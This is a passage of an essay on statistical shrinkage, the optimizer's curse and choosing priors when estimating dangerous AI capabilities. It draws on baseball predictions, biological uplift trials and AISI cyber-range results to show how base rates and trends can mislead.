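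Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, used the method to predict the batting averages of 18 major-league players for the rest of the 1970 season, after each had made 45 attempts. A batting average is the share of attempts that end in a hit, so .400 means 40%. They estimated from the data that a player's own record should get a weight of 0.209, so each prediction moved about 79% of the way from that record to the group's average.

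Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, measured on a scale that makes the noise about equal for all players. The shrunken prediction was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter whom Efron and Morris included to test the method on an extreme case. Clemente began the season at .400, and shrinkage lowered the prediction to .290. His average for the rest of the season was .346, so the raw figure was .054 too high and the shrunken one was .056 too low.

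Clemente's case matters for dangerous capabilities because the theorem covers only the total error. For a single player in a group of 18, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate can be more than four times that of the raw record. A laboratory that wants accurate scores for 18 models on average should therefore shrink the scores. If it mainly wants to know whether one of the models is dangerous, the theorem doesn't guarantee that shrinking will make that model's score more accurate.

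Efron and Morris also tried a compromise that limits how far a prediction can move from the player's own record. At one setting, it gave Clemente .351, very close to the truth, and the total error was still only a third of the raw error. But for Thurman Munson, who started at .178 and then hit .316, the limit made the prediction worse, lowering it from .244 under full shrinkage to .218. Recognizing that Clemente's start reflected skill and Munson's was bad luck required information beyond the 45 attempts, such as Clemente's record from other years. For an AI model, a different kind of test might provide that information.

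Shrinkage can also change the order of estimates when some measurements are noisier than others. Efron and Morris estimated rates of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, adjusted for the ages of the people tested. The city with the highest raw rate dropped to 12th place after shrinkage because its measurement was very imprecise, while the second-place city, which had a precise measurement, barely moved. A ranking of AI models that mixes short and long tests is likely to have the same problem, with noisy scores at both the top and the bottom.

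The benefit can be small. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used the same kind of weight to predict how 1,394 people would rate AI answers on a 100-point scale. Treating everyone alike gave a typical error of 25.52 points, and fitting each person separately gave 23.73. Shrinking the separate fits toward the average gave 23.33, an improvement of less than 2% over the separate fits. Much of the remaining error probably comes from variation in the ratings that no such adjustment could predict.

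### The optimizer's curse

Selecting the highest score makes the problem of luck worse, as *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes. Suppose someone makes unbiased estimates of the value of several options and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate will be too high on average, because the choice favours options whose errors happened to be positive. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten.

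On the virology test, ten models with a true ability of 20 would therefore produce a top score of about 35. Safety staff who test ten models and investigate the most alarming result should expect that model's true ability to be lower than its score. Smith and Winkler propose shrinking the estimates before comparing them. If the prior is right, the top model's shrunken estimate is correct on average, and no further correction for picking the highest is needed.

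Evaluators often report the best of many attempts. They have a good reason to do so, because an attacker would also use whatever works best, so the capability that matters is itself a maximum. Whether the curse applies to these evaluators is less obvious, and depends on what they are maximising.

Suppose that a model completes a dangerous task once in 100 attempts and a specialist confirms the result. The finding that the model can do the task does not need to be shrunk toward a base rate. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is also a real quantity, about 63% if the success rate is 1%. It fairly measures the help available to a user who can make 100 attempts and recognise a correct answer. A novice who cannot tell the correct answer from the failures gets much less help. If an unreliable grader picks the best answer, that answer's score again tends to be too high, because a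 grading error may have put it on top.

The curse also applies when testers compare methods by their measured success rates. Suppose five ways of prompting a model each have a true success rate of 30%, and each is tested on a separate set of 50 questions. The standard error of each score is about 6.5 percentage points, so the best of the five will score about 37.5% on average. Testers can avoid this bias by choosing the best method on one set of questions and then measuring it on a fresh set. Shrinkage can also correct for the luck in the first score. Either estimate may still be too low for the model, because an attacker might find a better method that the testers never tried.

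### Karnofsky's argument about large claims

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the case for shrinkage further in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). The essay was about comparing charities, some of which promise enormous benefits on the strength of rough calculations. The argument has four premises:

1. An estimate built from uncertain inputs contains error, even if it is right on average.
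2. People also have some idea of how large such quantities usually are, which gives them a prior.
3. A reasonable belief combines the prior with the estimate, and gives the estimate less weight when its error is larger.
4. When a claim is hard to check, its error tends to grow with its size.

From these it follows that a larger claim can justify a smaller estimate. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a claim of size X whose standard error is also X. The shrinkage formula becomes

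estimate = X / (1 + X²)

The estimate is highest, at 0.5, when the claim is 1. It falls to 0.4 for a claim of 2, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.01 for a claim of 100, so someone who wants to be believed does better here with a modest claim than with a spectacular one.

Most of the disagreement should be about whether error grows with the size of the claim. It often does when an analyst multiplies uncertain numbers. An estimate of deaths from AI-assisted attacks might multiply the chance that a model has a capability by the number of people who would misuse it, their chance of success and the deaths per attack. If one of those inputs is three times too high, the total is too, so larger totals have larger errors.

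A score on a question set is different, because its standard error depends mainly on the number of questions. On the virology test, a score of 70 instead of 45 would raise the estimate from 25 to 30. Higher scores then deserve more concern, though less than the raw scores suggest. Karnofsky's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a very large forecast of harm, but not to dismiss a very high test result.

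Where error does grow this way, the estimate returns to the prior mean as X increases, and the remaining uncertainty returns to that of the prior. A wild forecast is therefore not evidence of safety, and a developer who thought there was a 1% chance of severe harm before hearing it should still think so afterwards. The result also relies on a normal prior. If the prior is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more probable than under a normal curve, a large claim can deserve much more weight.

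### OpenAI's 2024 uplift study

A natural starting assumption for an uplift trial is that the model makes little difference. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that led to a dispute over how strong the evidence must be to change that assumption. The trial involved 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, while the other half had only the internet.

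Everyone answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from having the idea to releasing the agent. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised average completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so the difference between the groups may not be due to expertise.

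OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and that none of the gains was statistically significant. It had made 50 separate comparisons, one for each combination of five measures, five stages and two groups, so it applied the Bonferroni correction. If it counted all 50, each result had to be significant at the 0.1% level instead of the usual 5%. With 25 people in each arm, a gain would have to be almost twice as large to meet that threshold.

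Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. He said it suits a search through many unrelated possibilities, whereas this study had one obvious question from the start, whether the model made people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Its appendix describes one-sided t-tests and a second method that gave the same results, so Marcus was mistaken when he complained that the company had not named its statistical test.

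A single question chosen in advance needs no correction, as Marcus said, but the study reported five measures and did not present total accuracy as its one main outcome. Choosing that measure afterwards makes a chance result somewhat more likely. Marcus called for a larger follow-up with one preregistered test.

Two of his other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. He pointed out that in each of the five stages, more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it, and that five coin tosses would all come up heads only once in 32 times. But the same 50 experts answered all five sets of questions, so if the stronger experts happened to be in the GPT-4 half, that half would have tended to do better in every stage. He also noted that experts were four times as likely to reach that score on the formulation stage with GPT-4, but this was four people out of 25 against one out of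 25. If five successes were split at random between the two halves, at least four would land in the GPT-4 half about 17% of the time.

The correction classifies a result as significant or not, and a reader can easily take "not significant" to mean that the effect is zero. Shrinkage instead adjusts the size of the estimate. Suppose the experts' gain of 0.88 had a standard error of 0.5, and the prior for uplift had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate would then be 0.44, which is cautious but still half the measured gain.

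Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that "at most a mild uplift" might overstate the results. OpenAI also warned against relying on statistical significance, because the usual methods are designed to avoid false alarms, and missing a real effect could do much more harm. It added that nobody knew how large a gain in accuracy would be dangerous. A more precise estimate of the gain would not have answered that question.

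### The Active Site trial

Shrinkage can also make a model look more helpful, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA.

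The main outcome was finishing the three middle tasks, which form the core of the process. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them, as did five of the 76 without it. The risk ratio, the first success rate divided by the second, was 0.79, so the point estimate was that AI made success slightly less likely. Because there were only nine successes in total, the 95% interval was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62, and the result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

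The researchers had expected many more successes. They planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish, and subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27% in a survey. The researchers later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

They fitted a model that used all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. It used partial pooling, a form of shrinkage in which each task has its own estimate, informed partly by data from the other tasks. The estimated risk ratio for the core sequence rose from 0.79 to 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The model's estimated probability that AI helped was 78%.

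The estimate rose because the other evidence was more favourable to AI. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The nine people who finished the core sequence provided little information, so the results from everyone else had a large influence on the estimate. Shrinkage can raise or lower an estimate depending on where the group average lies, and here the average was more worrying than the raw result.

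The figure of 1.32 warrants caution, partly because Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Their models without pooling across tasks gave broadly similar overall results, so some of the rise may come from using data on all the tasks rather than from shrinkage. The interval also includes no effect and a modest disadvantage.

Unlike OpenAI's study, this trial did not correct for multiple comparisons across the four individual tasks after the first, because the researchers reasoned that each measured a distinct skill. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the advantage in cell culture was significant, with a p-value of 0.025. Dividing the 5% threshold by four would have lowered it to 0.0125, and the result would not have been significant. The headline results of the two studies therefore reflect different standards of proof as well as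 different tasks.

### A large effect on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found far more uplift in biology problems done at a computer. Novices with AI did better on seven of eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices with only the internet. The overall figure of 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, since they describe its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 that way. Accuracy itself rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to over 17%.

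On the one set without a gain, novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given both groups the paper explaining the method, and they think this removed much of the AI group's advantage in finding information. That would suggest that uplift depends on what the comparison group already has.

Ten people without a science background did most of the written tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds, did the longer programming tasks, usually one each. Giving the ten people more questions would reduce the random error from the choice of questions, but the results would still reflect their habits, which may not be typical of novices.

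The difference between the computer and laboratory results is too large for chance alone to explain. There is good reason to expect a difference, because laboratory work requires steady hands, healthy cells and the right reagents, while a written answer does not. Both results could be right, since the studies measured different things, and it would be a mistake to treat them as two noisy measurements of a single number called uplift.

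Suppose an analyst combined the two results anyway, overlooking the difference between an odds ratio and a ratio of success rates. Averaging the logarithms of 4.16 and the laboratory trial's ratio of about 1.4 for a typical task, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a combined uplift of 2.8 and an interval from 1.9 to 4.1. This interval is narrower than either study's own interval on the log scale, yet it excludes both studies' main estimates. The analyst would be confident in an estimate that describes neither laboratory work nor work at a computer.

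### Random error and shared bias

Averaging removes errors that differ from test to test, because some are too high and others too low, but it cannot remove an error that all the tests share. Zou and Liu set out the mathematics for combining several sources. If the sources' errors are independent and equally large, the variance of the combined estimate equals the variance of one source divided by the number of sources. If the sources also share a bias, adding more of them brings the combined estimate closer to the true value plus that bias, while the calculated uncertainty continues to shrink. With enough sources, the calculated interval will almost never contain the true value.

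Language models made highly correlated errors when asked to guess how features such as a house's size would affect an outcome. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.99 between repeated answers, rephrased questions and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. By the design-effect formula for correlated prompts, 20 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.95 contain about as much information as 1.05 independent answers. An analyst who treated them as independent would report an uncertainty more than four times too small.

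The same thing can happen with capability tests. Suppose a model's true ability is 45, but testers use weak prompts that lower every score by 25 points. One test with a standard error of 10 gives a 95% interval that contains the true value only 29% of the time. Averaging five such tests reduces the standard error to 4.5, and the interval then contains the true value about once in 7,000 times. Shrinking the estimate toward an average of 20 narrows the interval further. Five consistent results would look like strong evidence that the model was ordinary to someone reading the report.

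Shared bias can also exaggerate danger. If the answers to several question sets have leaked into a model's training data, its scores on all of them will be too high. If a developer wants to measure uplift in a laboratory, computer-based tests may all err in the same direction. Adding more questions would make the estimate of computer-based uplift more precise but would not provide more information about laboratory work.

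The main argument for shrinkage applies when errors are random and the cases are comparable. According to Fairall and Glinnan, pooling helps when it removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. A prior from outside the data has to meet the same condition. When Zou and Liu extended their test to 18 prediction problems, the priors they got from language models improved accuracy on six and reduced it on four. Using the data to set the prior's weight made a bad prior much less harmful.

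A developer who suspects a bias should deal with it before shrinking. If weak prompts lowered only the new model's score, by about 10 points, the observation becomes 55 instead of 45, and the estimate rises from 25 to 27. If the developer cannot tell the direction of the bias but thinks it has a standard deviation of 10 points, its variance of 100 belongs in the formula as part of the error:

error variance = (100 / number of tests) + 100

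Only the first term shrinks as tests accumulate, so the weight on the new results can never exceed 25/125, or 0.2, however many tests of this kind the developer runs. After the first few question sets, a different kind of test that is unlikely to share the bias is more useful than another question set.

Without such a test, the estimate stays near the average for earlier models. But testers may have used the same weak prompts on those models. If so, the average of 20 is also too low, and shrinkage pulls the new model's estimate toward a number with the same error.

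## Which base rate to use when capabilities keep rising

If each generation of models improves on the last, even an accurate average of earlier models predicts the next one poorly. The developer in the virology example could instead start from how fast scores have been rising or from how earlier warnings turned out, and these give different priors.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a base rate. The reference class problem is that most cases belong to several such sets, which often give different base rates, and there is no general statistical rule for choosing among them. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid for. Ten of the crowd were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred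 is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

Narrowing the reference class makes its members more similar to the new model but leaves fewer of them. A developer who includes only models as capable as the new one may find no past cases.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem becomes less serious when people make many predictions. If two forecasting methods often disagree, someone can check the outcomes of the cases where they disagree and learn that at least one method is wrong about those cases and how to correct it. But this does not settle a single case, which is all a developer has when deciding on one launch.

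### Four candidate classes

The simplest reference class consists of earlier models that lacked the capability. Using it gives a low prior, which falls further with each harmless release. Defenders of base rates usually have this class in mind when they point out that no model has ever had the capability.

Another reference class is earlier warnings about new technologies. Someone who accepts Holden Karnofsky's argument for distrusting large, hard-to-check claims would naturally use this class. It also gives a low prior, since many alarming predictions have failed. But failed warnings are hard to count. Programmers spent years repairing software before the year 2000, and people still disagree about whether the warnings of mass computer failure were false or the repairs worked. Most such warnings also concerned harm, so their record is little evidence of whether a model can do a particular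 task.

A third option is to take a forecast of AI progress and correct it for the errors of earlier forecasts. Several AI pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s expected human-level machines within decades and were wrong, whereas most forecasters in recent years have underestimated progress. A developer who uses the whole record might therefore lower a new forecast, while one who uses only the last few years would raise it.

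The last class is the trend in the model family's own scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, follows such a trend for hacking. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert hours, that the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The research organisation METR found a similar doubling time for software tasks, about 4.2 months. The prior from a trend depends on how close the last model came to the threshold.

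### A count and a trend compared

Laplace's rule of succession turns a count into a probability. If something has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens in the next trial is

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that before the first trial all values of p are equally likely. After n failures, the probability of each value is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and the average of p is 1/(n + 2). After 20 models without the capability, the rule therefore gives the next model a 1/22 chance, or about 4.5%, of having it.

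In 2021 Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy examined the rule as a way to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. He found "severe problems" with it, including that it gives the first trial a 50% chance of success. Few people would accept a 50% chance that the first language model could help someone build a biological weapon. If that chance were 1 in 100, a generalised version of the rule would give the next model a chance of 1/120, or about 0.8%, after 20 models without that capability. Davidson used several reference classes to choose more plausible starting values. His central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, but other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

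The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If the 20 models belong to six generations and the developer counts each generation as one trial, Laplace's rule gives 1/8, or 12.5%. Updated versions of a model make trials harder to count. AISI found that a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that the earlier version had not.

Now suppose the developer uses the scores instead. The last model scored 30, gains average 5 points per generation, and the capability threshold corresponds to a score of 40. The forecast for the next model is therefore 35. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is one standard deviation above the forecast, and the next model has about a 16% chance of reaching it.

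The two methods diverge further for later models. In the table, errors in separate generations are independent and add up, so the standard deviation grows to 7.1 and then 8.7.

| Chance of having the capability, as judged today | Laplace's rule | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Next generation | 4.5% | 16% |
| Two generations ahead | 4.5% | 50% |
| Three generations ahead | 4.5% | 72% |

If the next model lacked the capability, Laplace's rule would lower the chance for the one after it to 1/23. Extrapolating the trend would probably raise that chance, because a score below 40 would most likely still be above 30.

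The rule ignores the order of the cases, which contains most of the information when a quantity is rising. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson's framework likewise treats each year as a trial with a constant chance of success. If the last model had scored 10 instead of 30, the record would still be 20 absences and the rule would still give 4.5%, but the trend would put the chance below one in a million. Twenty absences are also almost equally likely whether the next model scores 36 or 41, because all the earlier models were well below the threshold either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so "it has never happened" is weak evidence about the next model.

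Laplace recognised the limits of counting. He used the number of past sunrises to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

Someone unsure which method to trust can give each a weight and update the weights as results come in. *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* gives an example that starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and an 80% weight on Laplace's rule. Because the rule assigns a high probability to early success, decades of failure raise the chance that AGI is impossible to 92% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 1.6%.

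The developer could compare three hypotheses: a constant chance, a continuing trend, and scores that level off below 40. Laplace's rule gives 20 absences in a row a probability of only 1/21, whereas they are nearly certain under the other two. If all three hypotheses start with equal weight, the constant chance ends with about 2% and the others with about 49% each, so the next model has roughly an 8% chance of the capability. The absences are strong evidence against a constant chance, but they cannot show whether progress will continue or stall, for which the recent scores are better evidence.

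### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

AISI's hacking tests show that a run of failures can end abruptly. The institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into and move through by itself. One range, called The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. No publicly released model had completed it before Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

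AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted route for an attacker. The models started with network access but no login details for the research systems, and had to gain administrative control of them. They received no instructions beyond that goal.

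AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with a twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12. With 12 successes in 12 runs, a success rate below 78% under the same conditions is implausible at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

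These conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. One Windows defence against the theft of login details was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in.

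AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI treats this as equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold. The error greatly weakens the evidence that the models can break in from outside, but has much less effect on the evidence that they can take over a network once inside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

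Other conditions may have made the models look less capable than they are. Zorz reports that better supporting software, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts, so its failures do not prove it lacked the capability.

Counting enough weak models can make a capability look arbitrarily unlikely. If a forecaster had known only that GPT-5.6 Sol failed, Laplace's rule would have given the next model, GPT-6 Astra, a 1/3 chance of succeeding. Adding 19 older models that would obviously have failed too lowers this to 1/22, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about GPT-6 Astra.

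The trend gave better warning but also underestimated how fast capabilities would rise. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already beaten AISI's February estimate by a wide margin. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Thesis9 writes that AISI had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year.

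A test with partial credit showed a less abrupt change between the same models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Long tasks can exaggerate improvements between models. If a single failure ended a 32-step attack, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would complete the attack 3% of the time, and one that succeeded at each step 99% of the time would complete it 72% of the time. Real agents can often retry a step, so the effect is usually smaller, but it is still a reason to track the number of steps completed, which can rise for several model generations before the first complete success.

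### How trends mislead

Defenders of base rates can reply that trends have misled people too. One reason is saturation, which occurs when models solve nearly everything in a test and their scores have little room to rise. Progress then seems to stop, so a forecast based on the test will be too low. AISI's set of hacking tasks had only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, partly because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon.

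Leaked test questions cause the opposite error by raising scores without a matching gain in ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, with its 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. Leakage may explain part of the gap, since the new flaws are less likely to have been in the training data, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit.

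A trend may also rest on very few models. AISI checked for this by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model had produced the trend. The check could not establish whether later models would follow the trend, and the next two did not. AISI describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a law.

The most serious objection is that test scores don't measure harm. AISI acknowledges that its trend does not show when AI will reach a particular threshold or how well it would perform against defended systems. In biology, large gains on computer-based tasks did not carry over to a laboratory trial.

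These are good reasons to widen the uncertainty around a trend, but they don't make the count more reliable. The developer relies on tests to decide that the 20 earlier models lacked the capability, so if those tests missed it in some of them, the count is wrong too.

### Building and reporting a prior

A defensible prior can use all four classes because they help answer different parts of the question. The trend can be used to forecast the score, and the errors of earlier forecasts show how uncertain that forecast is. Earlier models that scored well without having the real capability show how strongly a high score indicates that capability. The record of past warnings bears on whether a capability would lead to harm, so it belongs in a later step.

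The calculation has two parts:

chance of the capability = (chance of a high score × chance of the capability given a high score) + (chance of a low score × chance of the capability given a low score)

Suppose that half of the models scoring above 40 have the real capability, and 2% of those scoring below 40 do. The trend gives a 16% chance of a score above 40, so the prior is 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.02, or about 10%. If past forecasts missed by 10 points instead of 5, the chance of a score above 40 would be 31% and the prior about 17%. More uncertainty raises the prior here because the threshold is above the forecast.

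Nobody knows these inputs precisely, so a developer should report the result under several priors. The next table applies the likelihood ratios of the developer's weak test, 6 for a positive result and 0.44 for a clean one.

| Source of the prior | Prior | After a positive test | After a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, with a 1 in 100 chance for the first model | 0.8% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Laplace's rule | 4.5% | 22% | 2% |
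| Trend, adjusted for what a high score means | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Trend, if every score above 40 means the capability | 16% | 53% | 8% |

The test must be separate from the question set that supplied the trend. Once the new model has taken that question set, its score replaces the forecast, and using that score again as the test result would count the same evidence twice.

Developers could also record each method's predictions before they test a model, and compare them with the results across many models and capabilities. That would give them the large number of cases that Roth and Tolbert's approach needs. If a count gave 4.5% and a trend gave 16% in each of 50 independent cases, the count would predict about two capabilities and the trend eight. Five cases would be too few to distinguish the methods, because both would predict fewer than one capability.

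## When extreme evidence should not be pulled back

After settling on an average for earlier models, a developer must still decide how far from it a new model could plausibly be. This depends on the shape of the prior, especially its tail. Two priors that match for ordinary models can lead to probabilities of a dangerous capability that differ 500-fold after the same test.

### One score under two priors

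With a normal prior (mean 20, standard deviation 5) and a standard error of 10, shrinkage turned the new model's virology score of 45 into an estimate of 25, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If the capability threshold is a true ability of 40, it lies 3.35 standard deviations above the estimate, and the probability that the model exceeds it is about 0.04%.

The normal prior had nearly settled the matter before the test, because it gave a true ability above 40 a chance of only one in 32,000. Now suppose the developer thinks that one new model in 20 is a jump, meaning that a new training method or a much larger scale takes it well beyond its predecessors. A mixture prior allows for both possibilities. Here it puts 95% of its weight on the original normal curve and 5% on a second one with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The calculation then has four steps:

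1. Compare how well each component predicts the score. Ordinary models' scores have a mean of 20 and a variance of 25 + 100 = 125, so the probability density at 45 is 0.0029. Jump models' scores have a mean of 40 and a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, and the density at 45 is 0.0265. The likelihood ratio in favour of a jump is about 9.
2. Update the odds of a jump. They start at 5 to 95 and rise to 0.48, which is a probability of 32%.
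3. Apply shrinkage within each component. For an ordinary model, the estimate is still 25 and the chance of being above 40 is 0.04%. For a jump model, the estimate is halfway between 40 and 45, at 42.5, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Its chance of being above 40 is 64%.
4. Combine them. The exceedance probability is 0.32 × 64% + 0.68 × 0.04%, or about 21%. The mean estimate is 0.32 × 42.5 + 0.68 × 25, or about 31.

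The mean is still well below the threshold, so someone who saw only the mean would probably conclude the model was safe. Other scores show how differently the two priors behave.

| Score | Normal prior: estimate | Normal prior: chance above 40 | Mixture prior: estimate | Mixture prior: chance above 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22 | 0.003% | 23 | 1% |
| 45 | 25 | 0.04% | 31 | 21% |
| 60 | 28 | 0.4% | 48 | 83% |

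The mixture prior shrinks a score of 30 almost as much as the normal prior does, but it shrinks a score of 60 far less. Not every result becomes more alarming under the mixture prior, since a score of 30 lowers the chance of a true ability above 40 from 2.5% before the test to 1% after it.

### When the prior and the test conflict

If the prior and the test errors both follow normal curves, the estimate is always a compromise between the prior average and the score, however far apart they are. A score of 95 on the virology test would give an estimate of 35, which is three standard deviations above the average for earlier models and six standard errors below the score, so neither the earlier models nor the test result supports it. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, call such compromises unrealistic and review 50 years of work on heavy-tailed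 alternatives.

Philip Dawid gave conditions in 1973 under which a Bayesian calculation disregards one of two conflicting sources, and Anthony O'Hagan extended them in later papers, as Andrade and O'Hagan (2006) recount in *Bayesian robustness modeling using regularly varying distributions*. In simple cases, the calculation disregards the source with the heavier tail. If that is the prior, a very extreme score is probably real and the prior has little influence on the estimate, but if it is the test's errors, the score is probably a fluke and the estimate moves back toward the prior.

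Those who favour tail-sensitive estimates therefore have to consider the tail of the errors as well as the tail of the prior. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the virology questions leaked into the new model's training data, and a leak adds 25 points to the score on average. Under the mixture prior, the chance of a true ability above 40 falls from 21% to 14%, because the score could now be due to a leak rather than a jump in ability.

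### Estimators that limit the pull

Efron and Morris's compromise for the baseball players, the limited translation estimator, shrinks each score as usual but caps the size of the adjustment. With a cap of 10 points on the virology test, scores up to 32.5 shrink normally and all higher scores drop by 10, so 45 becomes 35. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) explains that the cap limits the largest error in any single case, which Stein's method does not.

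*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) obtains similar behaviour by changing the prior. It reanalyses the 18 players with three priors that have the same middle half but different tails. Under a normal prior, the adjustment toward the average grows in proportion to a player's distance from it. Under a somewhat heavier-tailed double exponential prior, the adjustment levels off, much as it does under limited translation. Under a Cauchy prior, whose density falls only as the inverse square of the distance, the adjustment eventually shrinks toward zero.

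The prediction for Roberto Clemente, who went on to hit .346, rose from .290 with the normal prior to .304 with the double exponential and .314 with the Cauchy. The Cauchy prior also reduced the total squared error by 5%, but all of that improvement came from Clemente. For the other 17 players combined, the published predictions imply a squared error about 6% higher than with the normal prior. Thurman Munson's prediction, already too low at .245, fell to .238. On this evidence, a heavy-tailed prior improves the prediction for an exceptional case and makes the other predictions modestly worse overall, so whether it helps in total depends on how many exceptional cases there are.

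Carlos Carvalho, Nicholas Polson and James Scott designed the horseshoe prior, published in 2010, for data in which most cases are noise and a few are large signals. As *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* (2019) describes it, each true value comes from a normal curve with its own spread:

true value of case i ~ normal(0, λᵢ² × τ²)

The global term τ is the same for every case and becomes small when most cases are near zero, so noise shrinks strongly. The local term λᵢ belongs to one case. It comes from a heavy-tailed distribution, so an occasional case can have a large λᵢ and escape most of the shrinkage. If the noise variance is 1, shrinkage removes this fraction of a score:

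1 / (1 + λᵢ² × τ²)

When τ is 1, the prior for the fraction of the score that shrinkage removes is highest near 0 and near 1, so its graph looks like a horseshoe. Under this prior, there is about a 20% chance that shrinkage removes less than a tenth of the score, and about a 20% chance that it removes more than nine-tenths.

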